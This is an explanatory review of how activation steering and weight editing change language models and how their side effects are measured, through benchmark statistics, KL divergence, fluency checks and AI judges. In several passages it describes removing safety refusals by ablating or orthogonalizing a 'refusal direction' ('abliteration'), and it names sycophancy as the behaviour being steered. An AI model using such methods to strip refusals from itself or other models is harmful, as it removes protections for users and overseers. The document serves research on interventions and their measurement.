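# Measuring the Capability Costs and Side Effects of Activation Steering and Weight Editing

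## Changing a model through its activations or through its weights

Activation steering and weight editing both change how a trained language model behaves. Steering alters the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text, while weight editing alters the stored numbers that govern those computations. Developers use these methods to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, adopt a style, flatter its users less or give a corrected fact. An intervention aimed at one behaviour may also lower the model's scores on unrelated tasks, make its writing worse or change other behaviours unintentionally.

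Suppose a chatbot is too sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. Its developers intervene, and it begins to contradict mistaken users. But it also makes more errors in arithmetic, or rambles, or turns down requests it used to accept. To measure this damage and judge whether a different intervention would have done less, the developers need to know what each intervention alters.

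### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "The Space Needle is in the city of", a competent model gives "Seattle" the highest probability. The model generates text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the sequence and repeating.

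A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds two contributions to it. The layer's attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, processes each token separately. The vector is therefore a running total for its token, which researchers call the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token and runs through 32 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

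The matrices used in this computation contain the model's parameters, or weights, about seven billion numbers in this case. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every user and prompt. Activations, such as the values in the residual stream, exist only while the computation runs and vary with the input.

### Interventions on activations

Steering works through a hook, a piece of code that changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters alone. The hook usually needs a steering vector: a direction in activation space associated with a behaviour. The common recipe takes two contrasting sets of examples, records the residual stream at one layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

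v = (mean activation on examples of the behaviour) − (mean activation on examples of its opposite)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built such a vector for sycophancy from multiple-choice questions. They wrote each question twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. Because the two versions differed in a single token, subtracting their activations largely cancelled the effects of topic and wording. Averaging over many pairs removed more of the noise.

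Activation addition puts the vector to use. At a chosen layer, the hook replaces each activation x with

x′ = x + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength of the push and, by its sign, the direction. This is the tool for turning a behaviour up or down by degrees. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B that people should eat nothing but dessert and asked for its opinion. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and a coefficient of 2, the model called it a great idea; at −2 it brought up the sugar and the fat and declined to recommend the diet. Larger coefficients spoiled the text, in the judgement of human readers and of GPT-4 as a grader, so they kept to a limited range. A coefficient of 2 has no fixed meaning outside its own experiment, because the force of the push depends on the length of v and on the size of the activations it joins.

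Directional ablation takes something away instead. Write r̂ for a direction scaled to length one. The hook then computes

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a single number that measures how far x extends along the direction r̂. Subtracting that much of r̂ leaves x with no component along it. This operation suits removing a behaviour that depends on one direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ablated one direction at all layers and token positions, which disabled the refusal of harmful requests in 13 open chat models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used a refined version of the method on models that refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to "kill" a Python process (a running program).

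A toy example with two numbers per token shows how activation addition and directional ablation differ. Suppose the first number measures sycophancy, and two tokens have the activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Activation addition with a push of −2 moves them to (1, 4) and (−3, 4), shifting both equally even though the second had no sycophancy to remove. Directional ablation moves both to (0, 4), a change of −3 for the first token and +1 for the second. Ablation avoids the overshooting that addition can cause, but in its standard form its strength can't be adjusted.

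### Interventions on weights

A weight edit is any change stored in the parameters, whether someone computes it by formula or obtains it by training. The one closest to steering is weight orthogonalization, which changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

After this edit, none of those matrices can write along r̂, and the edited model computes what the original would compute if a hook ablated r̂. Arditi and colleagues used the edit to produce models that no longer refuse and need neither a hook nor further training.

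Fine-tuning edits a model by training it further. The developer collects examples of the desired output (for the sycophantic chatbot, replies that disagree politely) and adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each making those outputs more probable. Full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, is the standard way to teach a model a task, a style or a broad behavior such as following instructions.

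Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, serves the same ends at a fraction of the memory and storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that the model in effect uses

W = W₀ + BA

A square matrix as wide as GPT-3 (12,288 numbers) has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have about 98,000 combined. The file that stores one adaptation of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A small file can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because BA acts on every input that passes through the matrix.

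Targeted parameter edits calculate changes to chosen matrices or components, typically to replace one stored fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one matrix in a middle-layer MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME uses the vector that arises when the model reads "Space Needle" as the key and finds a new value that leads the model to answer "Paris". It then solves for the change that makes the matrix return this value for this key while disturbing the other stored associations as little as possible. Sycophancy has no single subject to look up, so ROME would not help the chatbot's developers much. It is still relevant to side effects because it is the clearest attempt to limit damage through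 the editing formula itself.

### Three kinds of side effect

Researchers use "side effects" to mean lost ability, damaged text or changes in other behaviours. An intervention can cause any one of these without the others.

If the less sycophantic chatbot gets sums wrong that it used to get right, that loss of ability is a capability cost. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied activation addition to four models of seven to eight billion parameters and to seven behaviours, including sycophancy. Raj chose coefficients that appeared to keep the loss on three general benchmarks within three percentage points. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used to choose the coefficients, fell by an average of 10.24 points across all seven behaviours, steered up and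 down. With only 64 questions in the test, the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

A chatbot may still be able to do a sum but produce damaged text, repeating itself, wandering off the question or failing to stop. When Raj steered Llama 3.1, 12 of 288 sets of matched responses contained one that was still going after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from steering refusal or hallucination, and none from steering sycophancy. A multiple-choice benchmark cannot detect this kind of failure, because the model only has to rank a few options. When a test requires the model to write out its working, damaged text can be mistaken for lost ability, because an answer that never reaches a number counts as wrong.

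The chatbot may also keep its arithmetic and grammar but treat people differently, for instance by refusing more. Such changes in off-target behaviour are easy to miss if only arithmetic and grammar are checked. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured capability, coherence and off-target behaviour separately. Their method combines a hook with a weight edit. They fine-tuned models on sycophantic examples while a hook added the sycophancy vector, then removed the hook. The training should write less sycophancy into the weights because the hook already supplies it. As they raised the coefficient on Qwen2.5-7B, coherence held up and the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%. But the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded fell from 20% to 14%, so the model had become more likely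 to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

Each of those figures comes from a single run, and shifts of that size could be noise. The corresponding result for a hallucination vector is too large to plausibly be noise. On the same Qwen model, success on HarmBench dropped from 72.3% to 4.4%, while MMLU stayed just as steady and so did not reflect the change. Some of the drop probably came from restoring refusals that the hallucination training data had weakened, as Tang and colleagues suggest.

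Sometimes an unintended change is hard to distinguish from the intended one. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model steered against sycophancy on statements about established facts. The model's agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%, while its agreement with false ones stayed close to zero, where it had been before steering. The steering had made the model less agreeable in general, but it would have looked successful if the test had counted only how often the model contradicted its users.

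Papers define "side effects" differently. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use the term only for changes in behaviours other than the one being steered. They scored 67 behaviours and found that steering one shifted roughly 22 to 33 others, after restricting the coefficients to a range in which the text did not degenerate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, count changes in task capabilities, language quality, and safety and reliability as side effects, and average eleven measures into one composite score. A method could do well under either definition and badly under the other.

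### Temporary and permanent changes

Suppose the developers accept that making the chatbot less sycophantic also makes it somewhat worse at arithmetic. If they used a hook, they can switch it off for a mathematics question. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, that lets each request override the steering vector, the coefficient and the layers. An edit to the weights, however, affects every prompt for everyone who runs the edited model. A two-point loss in arithmetic therefore matters less when steering is on for one request in a hundred than when the loss is in a model file that thousands of people download.

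A weight edit can also be reversed. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator who has merged a LoRA edit into the weights can subtract the product BA and add a different one, although serving several merged versions in one batch is awkward. A steering hook that stays on at one setting for all users exposes every use to its side effects, just as a weight edit does. Switching the hook on and off helps only if the rule for doing so is good, and a single conversation may contain both an opinion that the chatbot should resist and a sum that it should get right. Wang and colleagues note that ablation stored in the weights has the advantage of adding nothing to memory use or running time.

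In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning or LoRA. They argue that steering is a form of model adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting, and propose eight criteria for judging all such methods. Two of these bear directly on capability costs and side effects. Reversibility is how easily a change can be undone. Specificity is how well a change hits its target with little spillover and little loss of general ability, so it combines capability cost and off-target behaviour in one rating. They consider steering both reversible and specific, and fault full fine-tuning for forgetting and unintended drift.

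Their paper is conceptual and draws on published results, but it is not a systematic survey, and they call the ratings indicative. The rating for specificity looks the most doubtful. Later in 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on LoRA, supervised fine-tuning and a wide range of steering methods, and found that side effects generally grew as steering had a stronger effect on its target. If so, a steering method's specificity varies with the steering coefficient, and no single rating can be compared with that of fine-tuning.

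## Benchmark scores and divergence from the original model

If side effects grow with the strength of an intervention, the developers of the less sycophantic chatbot need to measure the damage at every setting they try. Researchers usually use one of two measures. A benchmark score counts the test questions that the changed model answers correctly. It measures ability directly, but it requires many questions and covers only the skills they test. A divergence measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. It needs no answer key and takes little computation on any text, but it measures only change, so researchers have to show separately that the change is linked to lost ability.

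### Four benchmarks and two ways of scoring

MMLU contains four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. ARC contains science questions from school exams, and most studies use its harder part, ARC-Challenge. Each HellaSwag question has the start of an everyday scene and four possible endings, only one of which is plausible. GSM8K contains school math problems that take several steps to solve.

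MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice benchmarks, and researchers often score them without generating any text. For an MMLU question, the scoring program runs the model once over the question and its options, then takes whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the answer. For HellaSwag, Raj ran the model over each ending and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token. For GSM8K, the model writes out a solution, and the program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key.

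A severely damaged model can still rank the correct letter above the other three. Suppose the original model gives the right answer, "B", a probability of 0.70. After steering, "B" has 0.02, the other letters have 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.95 is spread over tokens that make no sense as an answer. The benchmark still counts the answer as correct, although the steered model would almost certainly produce nonsense if it wrote its own reply.

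Errors can also accumulate when a model writes out a solution, because each token becomes input for the next. If an intervention gave each token an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, only 22% of 150-token solutions would avoid such an error, compared with 99% of one-token answers.

Where the steering vector is added can sharpen this contrast further. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) added a vector at the last token position of models with seven to nine billion parameters. This steers every step when a model generates text, since each new token is the last one in turn, but it acts only once when a multiple-choice question is scored in a single pass. MMLU accuracy stayed flat across their whole range of coefficients. When they steered all positions as a check, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They replaced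 MMLU with GSM8K as their main test, using 200 questions per setting and marking unfinished answers as wrong.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar collapse. The competing methods, at their best settings, failed on MMLU when the hook acted on all tokens instead of only the last prompt token, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. A flat MMLU curve is therefore weak evidence of harmlessness unless the hook was applied the same way in the test as it will be in use.

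Scores for written answers can also be wrong, because a correct solution earns nothing if the scoring program cannot find the number in it. Bhandari and Wade corrected their extraction program, which changed the marks on 1,644 answers. After the correction, one Llama run that had seemed to reduce capability too much to include turned out to be acceptable. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations by a chosen angle instead of adding a vector, used two scoring rules on a shortened GSM8K. The strict rule requires a set answer format, while the flexible rule accepts the last number in the text. Scores fluctuated from one angle to the next because both rules are sensitive to formatting. Reporting the share of unfinished and unreadable answers alongside the score, as Bhandari and Wade did, helps distinguish arithmetic errors from formatting problems.

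Multiple-choice benchmarks are still popular because they take less compute to run. Yang and colleagues ran MMLU, which is multiple choice, for all 500 concepts they steered their models toward. They ran MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, for only 50.

### When a change in score is real

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of that score is

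√(p(1 − p)/N)

An accuracy of 65% on 1,500 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors on either side, runs from 62.6% to 67.4%.

A comparison between the original and the changed model involves two such scores. If each had come from its own set of questions, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. But both models answer the same questions, and a question that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that the analysis should therefore compare the models question by question. Write b for the share of questions that the intervention turns from right to wrong, and c for the share it turns from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is c − b, and its standard error is

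√((b + c − (b − c)²)/N)

Suppose that, on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, the intervention changes 60 answers (4%) from right to wrong and 45 (3%) from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one point with a standard error of about 0.7. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so the drop is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapt for language models, gives the same result. It uses only the 105 answers that flipped, leaving out the 1,395 questions on which the two models agree. If the intervention had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 60 or more losses out of 105 would occur about 9% of the time. With the same flip rates, a measured one-point loss would need about 2,700 questions to be significant at the usual 5% level. A study would need about 5,500 to have an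 80% chance of detecting a true loss of that size. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so studies with too few questions could often have used more.

Ignoring that both models answered the same questions can make real damage look like noise. In a case that Kübler and colleagues consider typical, where accuracy is near 50% and 10% of answers change between correct and incorrect, this would overstate the standard error by a factor of 2.2. Using a paired test, they found clear evidence of a 0.79-point loss in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with less precise attention computations.

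Answers can also flip without changing the score. If the intervention had turned 60 answers wrong and 60 right, accuracy would have stayed at 65% while 8% of the answers changed. Some researchers propose using the flip rate to measure degradation. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip in an unchanged model, because rounding errors vary with the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. They cite accuracy shifts of up to nine points in reasoning models from these causes. It therefore makes sense to test the unsteered model with the same code and batches, setting the coefficient to zero.

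Many capability checks in steering papers are too small to support strong conclusions. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 MMLU questions to test the effect of ablating a direction. Qwen3-8B started at 63.4% and lost 0.6 points (three questions) at the lowest strength and 2.8 points (14 questions) at the highest. The larger drop would be distinguishable from chance if 7% of answers changed between right and wrong, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but not if 15% did, which gives 1.7 points.

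A trend across many settings is stronger evidence than a single comparison. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports MMLU drops of only one to three points, but across the eleven coefficients tested, accuracy declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Noise in the choice of questions would not normally produce that pattern. Similarly, Raj found 14 clear declines on GSM8K, far more than the one or two that chance alone would produce, although each model was tested on the same small set of questions throughout.

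Large losses are easier to distinguish from measurement error. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), the standard errors were about 0.4 points for MMLU and HellaSwag and 1.3 for GSM8K. One weight edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.81 points, more than ten times the standard error. Averages and summary descriptions can hide such losses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes performance on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as virtually unchanged by steering, but the largest changes it lists include 8.5 and 12.3 points.

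To show that a loss is small, it is not enough to fail to detect one; researchers have to set the largest loss they would tolerate and check that the interval excludes anything worse. In the worked example, the interval extends down to −2.3 points, so the data exclude a loss of three points but not a loss of two. Bhandari and Wade set a margin of three points when they compared the loss from steering in compressed and uncompressed models. With 200 questions per setting, the result was inconclusive for each individual model, and one comparison fell within the margin only when they pooled three models.

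### KL divergence, cross-entropy and perplexity

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities for the same tokens. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the changed model gives it qᵢ, then

KL(original ‖ changed) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

For each token, the formula divides the original model's probability by the modified model's and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

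For example, the original model might assign probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to the three tokens in its vocabulary, and an intervention might change them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

| Token | Original p | Changed q | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.1079 | −0.0925 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.0446 | 0.0558 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.0405 | 0.0608 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

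The divergence is 0.023 nats with the original's probabilities as weights and 0.024 with the changed model's.

Cross-entropy loss compares a model with a text instead of with another model. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.70 for the right token contributes 0.36 nats, and 0.60 contributes 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Raj reports that steering raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by 6.63% on average, which corresponds to about 0.064 nats of extra loss per token.

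If the original model generates the text by sampling, the expected rise in cross-entropy equals KL(original ‖ changed). In the example, expected loss rises by 0.023 nats, from 0.802 to 0.825, and perplexity rises from 2.23 to 2.28. The equality does not hold for text written by people, and the loss can even fall. If the next word in an article were the second token, the changed model would have a lower loss there than the original (1.39 against 1.61), though the KL would still be 0.023.

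*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that steering must increase cross-entropy on the training data. The proof assumes that the model is already well trained on that data, so steering has little room to improve its predictions. Developers train chat models further to write replies, so the theorem does not determine whether steering will raise or lower a chat model's loss on Wikipedia text.

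KL divergence is positive whether a change helps or harms. It rises when the intervention corrects a digit the original model would have gotten wrong, and also when the intervention changes a correct digit to a wrong one. The size of the divergence is also a poor guide to harm. A chatbot that opens its replies with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" may show a large divergence at the first token without being any worse. A single wrong digit introduced by the intervention in a 100-token solution might contribute 2 nats at its own position and only 0.02 to the average, yet it makes the answer wrong.

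### Choices that change the figure

A KL value means little unless readers know how the researchers calculated it. The order of the two models made almost no difference in the table, because no probability changed by a large factor. Suppose instead that the changed model gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, nearly ruling out the third. KL(original ‖ changed) would be 0.38 nats and the reverse only 0.12. KL(original ‖ changed) weights by the original's probabilities, so it penalizes the loss of continuations to which the original gave substantial probability. The reverse weights by the changed model's probabilities and is more sensitive to tokens that the original would hardly ever have produced, so it may suit a developer worried about gibberish. Steering studies commonly put the original first. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*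 (2026) does this and also divides KL by the size of the steering effect, so that stronger interventions do not look worse merely because they have a larger effect.

The choice of which tokens to measure matters at least as much. Some tools compute KL only for the first token of a reply, which takes one pass through each model. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured the divergence at each token in two chat models steered toward compliance or toward output in JSON, a structured data format. The divergence peaked within the first few tokens and then settled quickly, so the first tokens give a higher figure than the reply as a whole. They would give a lower figure if an intervention disturbed the reasoning later in a reply but not its opening.

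To measure KL over a whole reply, researchers must choose a text to give both models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) disabled attention components one after another, gave the altered and unaltered models the unaltered model's own response, and averaged KL over its tokens. Without a shared text, the models would be continuing different sentences after the first word on which their outputs differed, and the comparison would mix the effects of the intervention and the new context.

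The average divergence per token also differs from the divergence of the whole response. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) gives the whole-response divergence as the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts sampled from the first of the two distributions. An average of 0.02 nats per token over 200 tokens is therefore 4 nats for the response. If the texts come from anywhere else, such as a web corpus, the averaged sum no longer exactly equals the divergence of the response.

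Some measures that look like KL use only the token that appears in the text. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, took the original model's reply and averaged how much log-probability each of its tokens lost in the changed model. If the reply used the first token in the table, this measure would give ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.154 nats, while the full KL is 0.023, so a threshold set for one measure can't be used for the other.

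Researchers also use different kinds of text. Arditi and colleagues measured cross-entropy on standard text and on the model's own generations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) computes KL on neutral sentences, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use prompts unrelated to the steered behaviour and a fixed span of 16 tokens. Neutral text helps avoid counting an intervention's intended effect as damage. For example, a successful intervention against sycophancy should change the probabilities on a prompt that invites flattery. But neutral sentences may contain no arithmetic or program code, in which case damage to those skills will barely affect the result.

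A rare failure can go unnoticed if only the mean divergence is reported. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.01 nats and one has 5 nats, the mean is about 0.06 nats, the same as if all 100 had a divergence of 0.06. A developer who cares about the occasional ruined reply needs the highest values as well as the mean.

### Whether KL predicts lost ability

Several studies use KL to set the strength of steering. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), which steers models toward shorter reasoning, scales its vector so that the divergence stays under a bound. Luo and colleagues give an approximation that explains why a bound of this kind is better than a limit on the length of the vector. For a vector v and a small coefficient c,

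KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the divergence. Two vectors of equal length can also disturb the output by very different amounts, because one may point where the model is sensitive and the other where it is not. The square law does not last. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) steered with multipliers from 5 to 20 and found that KL rose almost in a straight line for eight of the ten cases it fitted.

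In that work, the procedure rejected any strength that produced a KL divergence of 12 nats or more, because the output was then too disrupted to give the intended answer, and tried again with a lower strength. This is a sound use of KL, but 12 nats is a very large divergence, and chatbot developers are more likely to be choosing between settings at 0.05 and 0.1 nats.

Interventions with equal KL divergence on neutral text can have very different effects on other tasks. Luo and colleagues adjusted 960 control directions in Qwen3-14B until each had a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, then measured how far each moved the model's score on an anti-sycophancy test. The real steering vector moved the score by 4.23, while 95% of the directions drawn at random from the whole activation space moved it by less than 2.35. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also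 warns that equal KL need not mean equal disruption of particular tasks.

Young tested the link between first-token KL and ability directly, but with weight edits instead of hooks. The edits removed refusal from ten open models, and an automated process searched for versions with a first-token KL of at most 0.1 nats on harmless prompts. Across 56 edited models, Young compared first-token KL with the average change on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The rank correlation was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.24, so first-token KL had almost no value for predicting the change in scores. The two worst models lost 21.4 and 8.1 points on average, though both were within the KL limit. The worse one lost 53 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while its GSM8K score hardly changed.

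Divergence measured over whole replies correlated more strongly with the change in benchmark scores, at −0.48 (interval −0.66 to −0.24). Models that had moved further from the original tended to lose more on the benchmarks, but this relationship leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

Young kept only models with a first-token KL below 0.1, which limits the null result because a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies. First-token KL could still distinguish a mild edit from one that ruins the model, with a KL of 5 nats. Most of the edited models also lost very little, so benchmark noise accounts for much of the variation in scores that KL was used to predict. Even so, a KL below 0.1 does not guarantee a small loss, since one model below that limit lost 21 points, which is too much to be noise.

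The evidence for steering hooks is less direct. Across the settings Raj chose, stronger steering tended to produce a larger rise in cross-entropy on WikiText-2, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This does not show that cross-entropy predicts which abilities suffer. Research on fine-tuning also uses KL to predict forgetting, but fine-tuning changes the model in a different way, so a relation found there may not hold for a vector added at one layer.

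KL is most useful to the chatbot's developers as a first filter. They can compute it over whole replies to varied harmless prompts, including some arithmetic and code, and discard the settings with extreme values. To choose among the remaining settings, they need tests in which the model writes out its answers, with enough questions to detect the loss they care about.

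## Fluency and unintended changes in behaviour

Benchmark scores can miss damaged text and changes in behaviours other than the one researchers steered. To detect these, researchers have to grade text that has no answer key and decide which other behaviours to check.

### Perplexity, repetition and replies that do not stop

The least compute-intensive way to grade a reply is to measure its perplexity under a second model, often the original model without the hook. The steered model writes the reply, and the second model assigns a probability to each token in it. Garbled text gets low probabilities and therefore a high perplexity. The steered model is a poor scorer of its own writing because the vector that led it to produce odd words also makes it assign those words higher probabilities.

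Perplexity can make repetitive text look fluent. Suppose a reply begins with 20 sensible tokens, at a perplexity of 10, and then repeats them nine times. Once the pattern is clear, a language model may give each repeated token a probability of about 0.95. The perplexity of the whole 200-token reply is then about 1.3, which is far better than a normal reply would score. Perplexity can also be high when an intervention has worked as intended. If the original chatbot nearly always agreed with its users, it will assign a low probability to a polite contradiction, however well written.

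Counting repetitions detects replies that loop. One measure divides the number of distinct three-word sequences in a text by the total number. A ten-word sentence written ten times contains 98 three-word sequences, of which only 10 are distinct, so its ratio is 0.10. The ratio does not detect nonsense that never repeats, and it is low for some good text, such as a table or a computer program. It also tends to fall as replies get longer, so a steering vector that makes replies longer can look harmful.

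Ong and colleagues combined the two measures to look for coefficients that left the text intact. They accepted a range of coefficients only if perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and the share of unique content stayed at 0.3 or above in every sampled reply.

Researchers look for replies that fail to stop by counting how many reach the token limit, so the count depends on the limit they set. Ong and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, which is enough for most ordinary answers to finish. Yang and colleagues allowed 150 when they tested responses to harmful requests, which is enough to see whether the model refuses but not whether it would have stopped on its own. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they may reach even a high limit when they are working normally.

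A different test measures the steered model's perplexity on existing text, as Raj did with Wikipedia articles. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends this test with high-quality text such as the OpenAssistant collection of conversations. The test can't show whether the model's own replies repeat themselves or drift off topic. The post also criticises many steering papers for leaving out degradation or measuring it in ways that understate it.

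### Ratings by an AI judge

A reply can pass all these checks and still ignore the question. To test for that, researchers usually have another language model rate the reply. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the target concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. On such a coarse scale, a fluent reply with minor slips and a flawless one can both score 2.

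Ong and colleagues got finer scores from a four-point scale by averaging the ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave each one. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4, the reply scores 3.4. A small change in the reply can then change the score even when the most probable rating stays the same.

The main worry about judges is that stylistic features such as headings, a confident tone or length may raise a rating without improving the answer, and steering often changes these features. Ong and colleagues estimated that reply length could account for at most 19% of the variation in the side effects they measured. They also had Qwen-3.6-27B, a judge from a different model family, rate some of the replies again, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

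Two judges can share a bias, however, and the comparison with a human was less reassuring. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, working from drafts that a language model had written. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and passed the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The test was small, with one rater and 20 replies per behaviour, but it gives little reason to trust the judge on the other eleven.

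Judges' scores also depend on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues tested activation addition with ordinary difference-of-means vectors on Gemma-2-2B. Steering lowered fluency by 0.26 points on the two-point scale for English prompts. The average loss for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts was more than twice as large, at 0.58 points, although the replies expressed the target concepts just as strongly.

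### Combining effect, relevance and fluency

With three ratings for each reply, it is tempting to average them. But an ordinary mean lets a strong effect make up for unreadable text. Yang and colleagues instead follow AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, in using the harmonic mean. For a concept score C, a relevance score I and a fluency score F, it is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it counts as zero if any of the three scores is zero.

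| Reply | Effect | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong but awkward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Strong but unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The unreadable reply scores higher than the mediocre one under the ordinary mean, but lowest under the harmonic mean. A small score has a large reciprocal, which makes up most of the sum in the denominator, so high scores elsewhere can't compensate for it.

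The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose half of a model's replies express the concept in gibberish (2, 2, 0) and the other half are fluent but leave the concept out (0, 2, 2). Every reply then has a harmonic mean of zero. Averaging each rating over all replies first would give 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Yang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the score for each reply before averaging.

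The harmonic mean is useful for choosing a coefficient but poor at measuring side effects. A vector scores zero whether it has no effect or destroys the text, and the score leaves out anything its three ratings don't cover. A-PSR, a method that learns a steering vector and varies its strength from token to token, beat a prompting baseline on this score. On Gemma-2-9B, at the coefficient with the best score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2. But performance across eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, bias and refusal, fell by an average of 12% of each measure's range, and the prompting baseline did less damage.

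### Steering by choosing sentences

Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG) provides a useful comparison for fluency because it leaves the model's activations and weights unchanged. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They had reasoning models answer prompts that tested six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. They cut each response off after every sentence, had the model complete it many times and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. They then trained a probe, a small predictor, to estimate that frequency from the model's activations at the end of a sentence.

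During generation, the model writes ten candidates for the next sentence. The probe scores them, and FPCG keeps the one that makes the behaviour most likely, or least likely to suppress it. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, FPCG lowered the share of sycophantic verdicts from 69.7% to 13.8% when used to suppress sycophancy, and raised it to 93.9% when used to encourage sycophancy.

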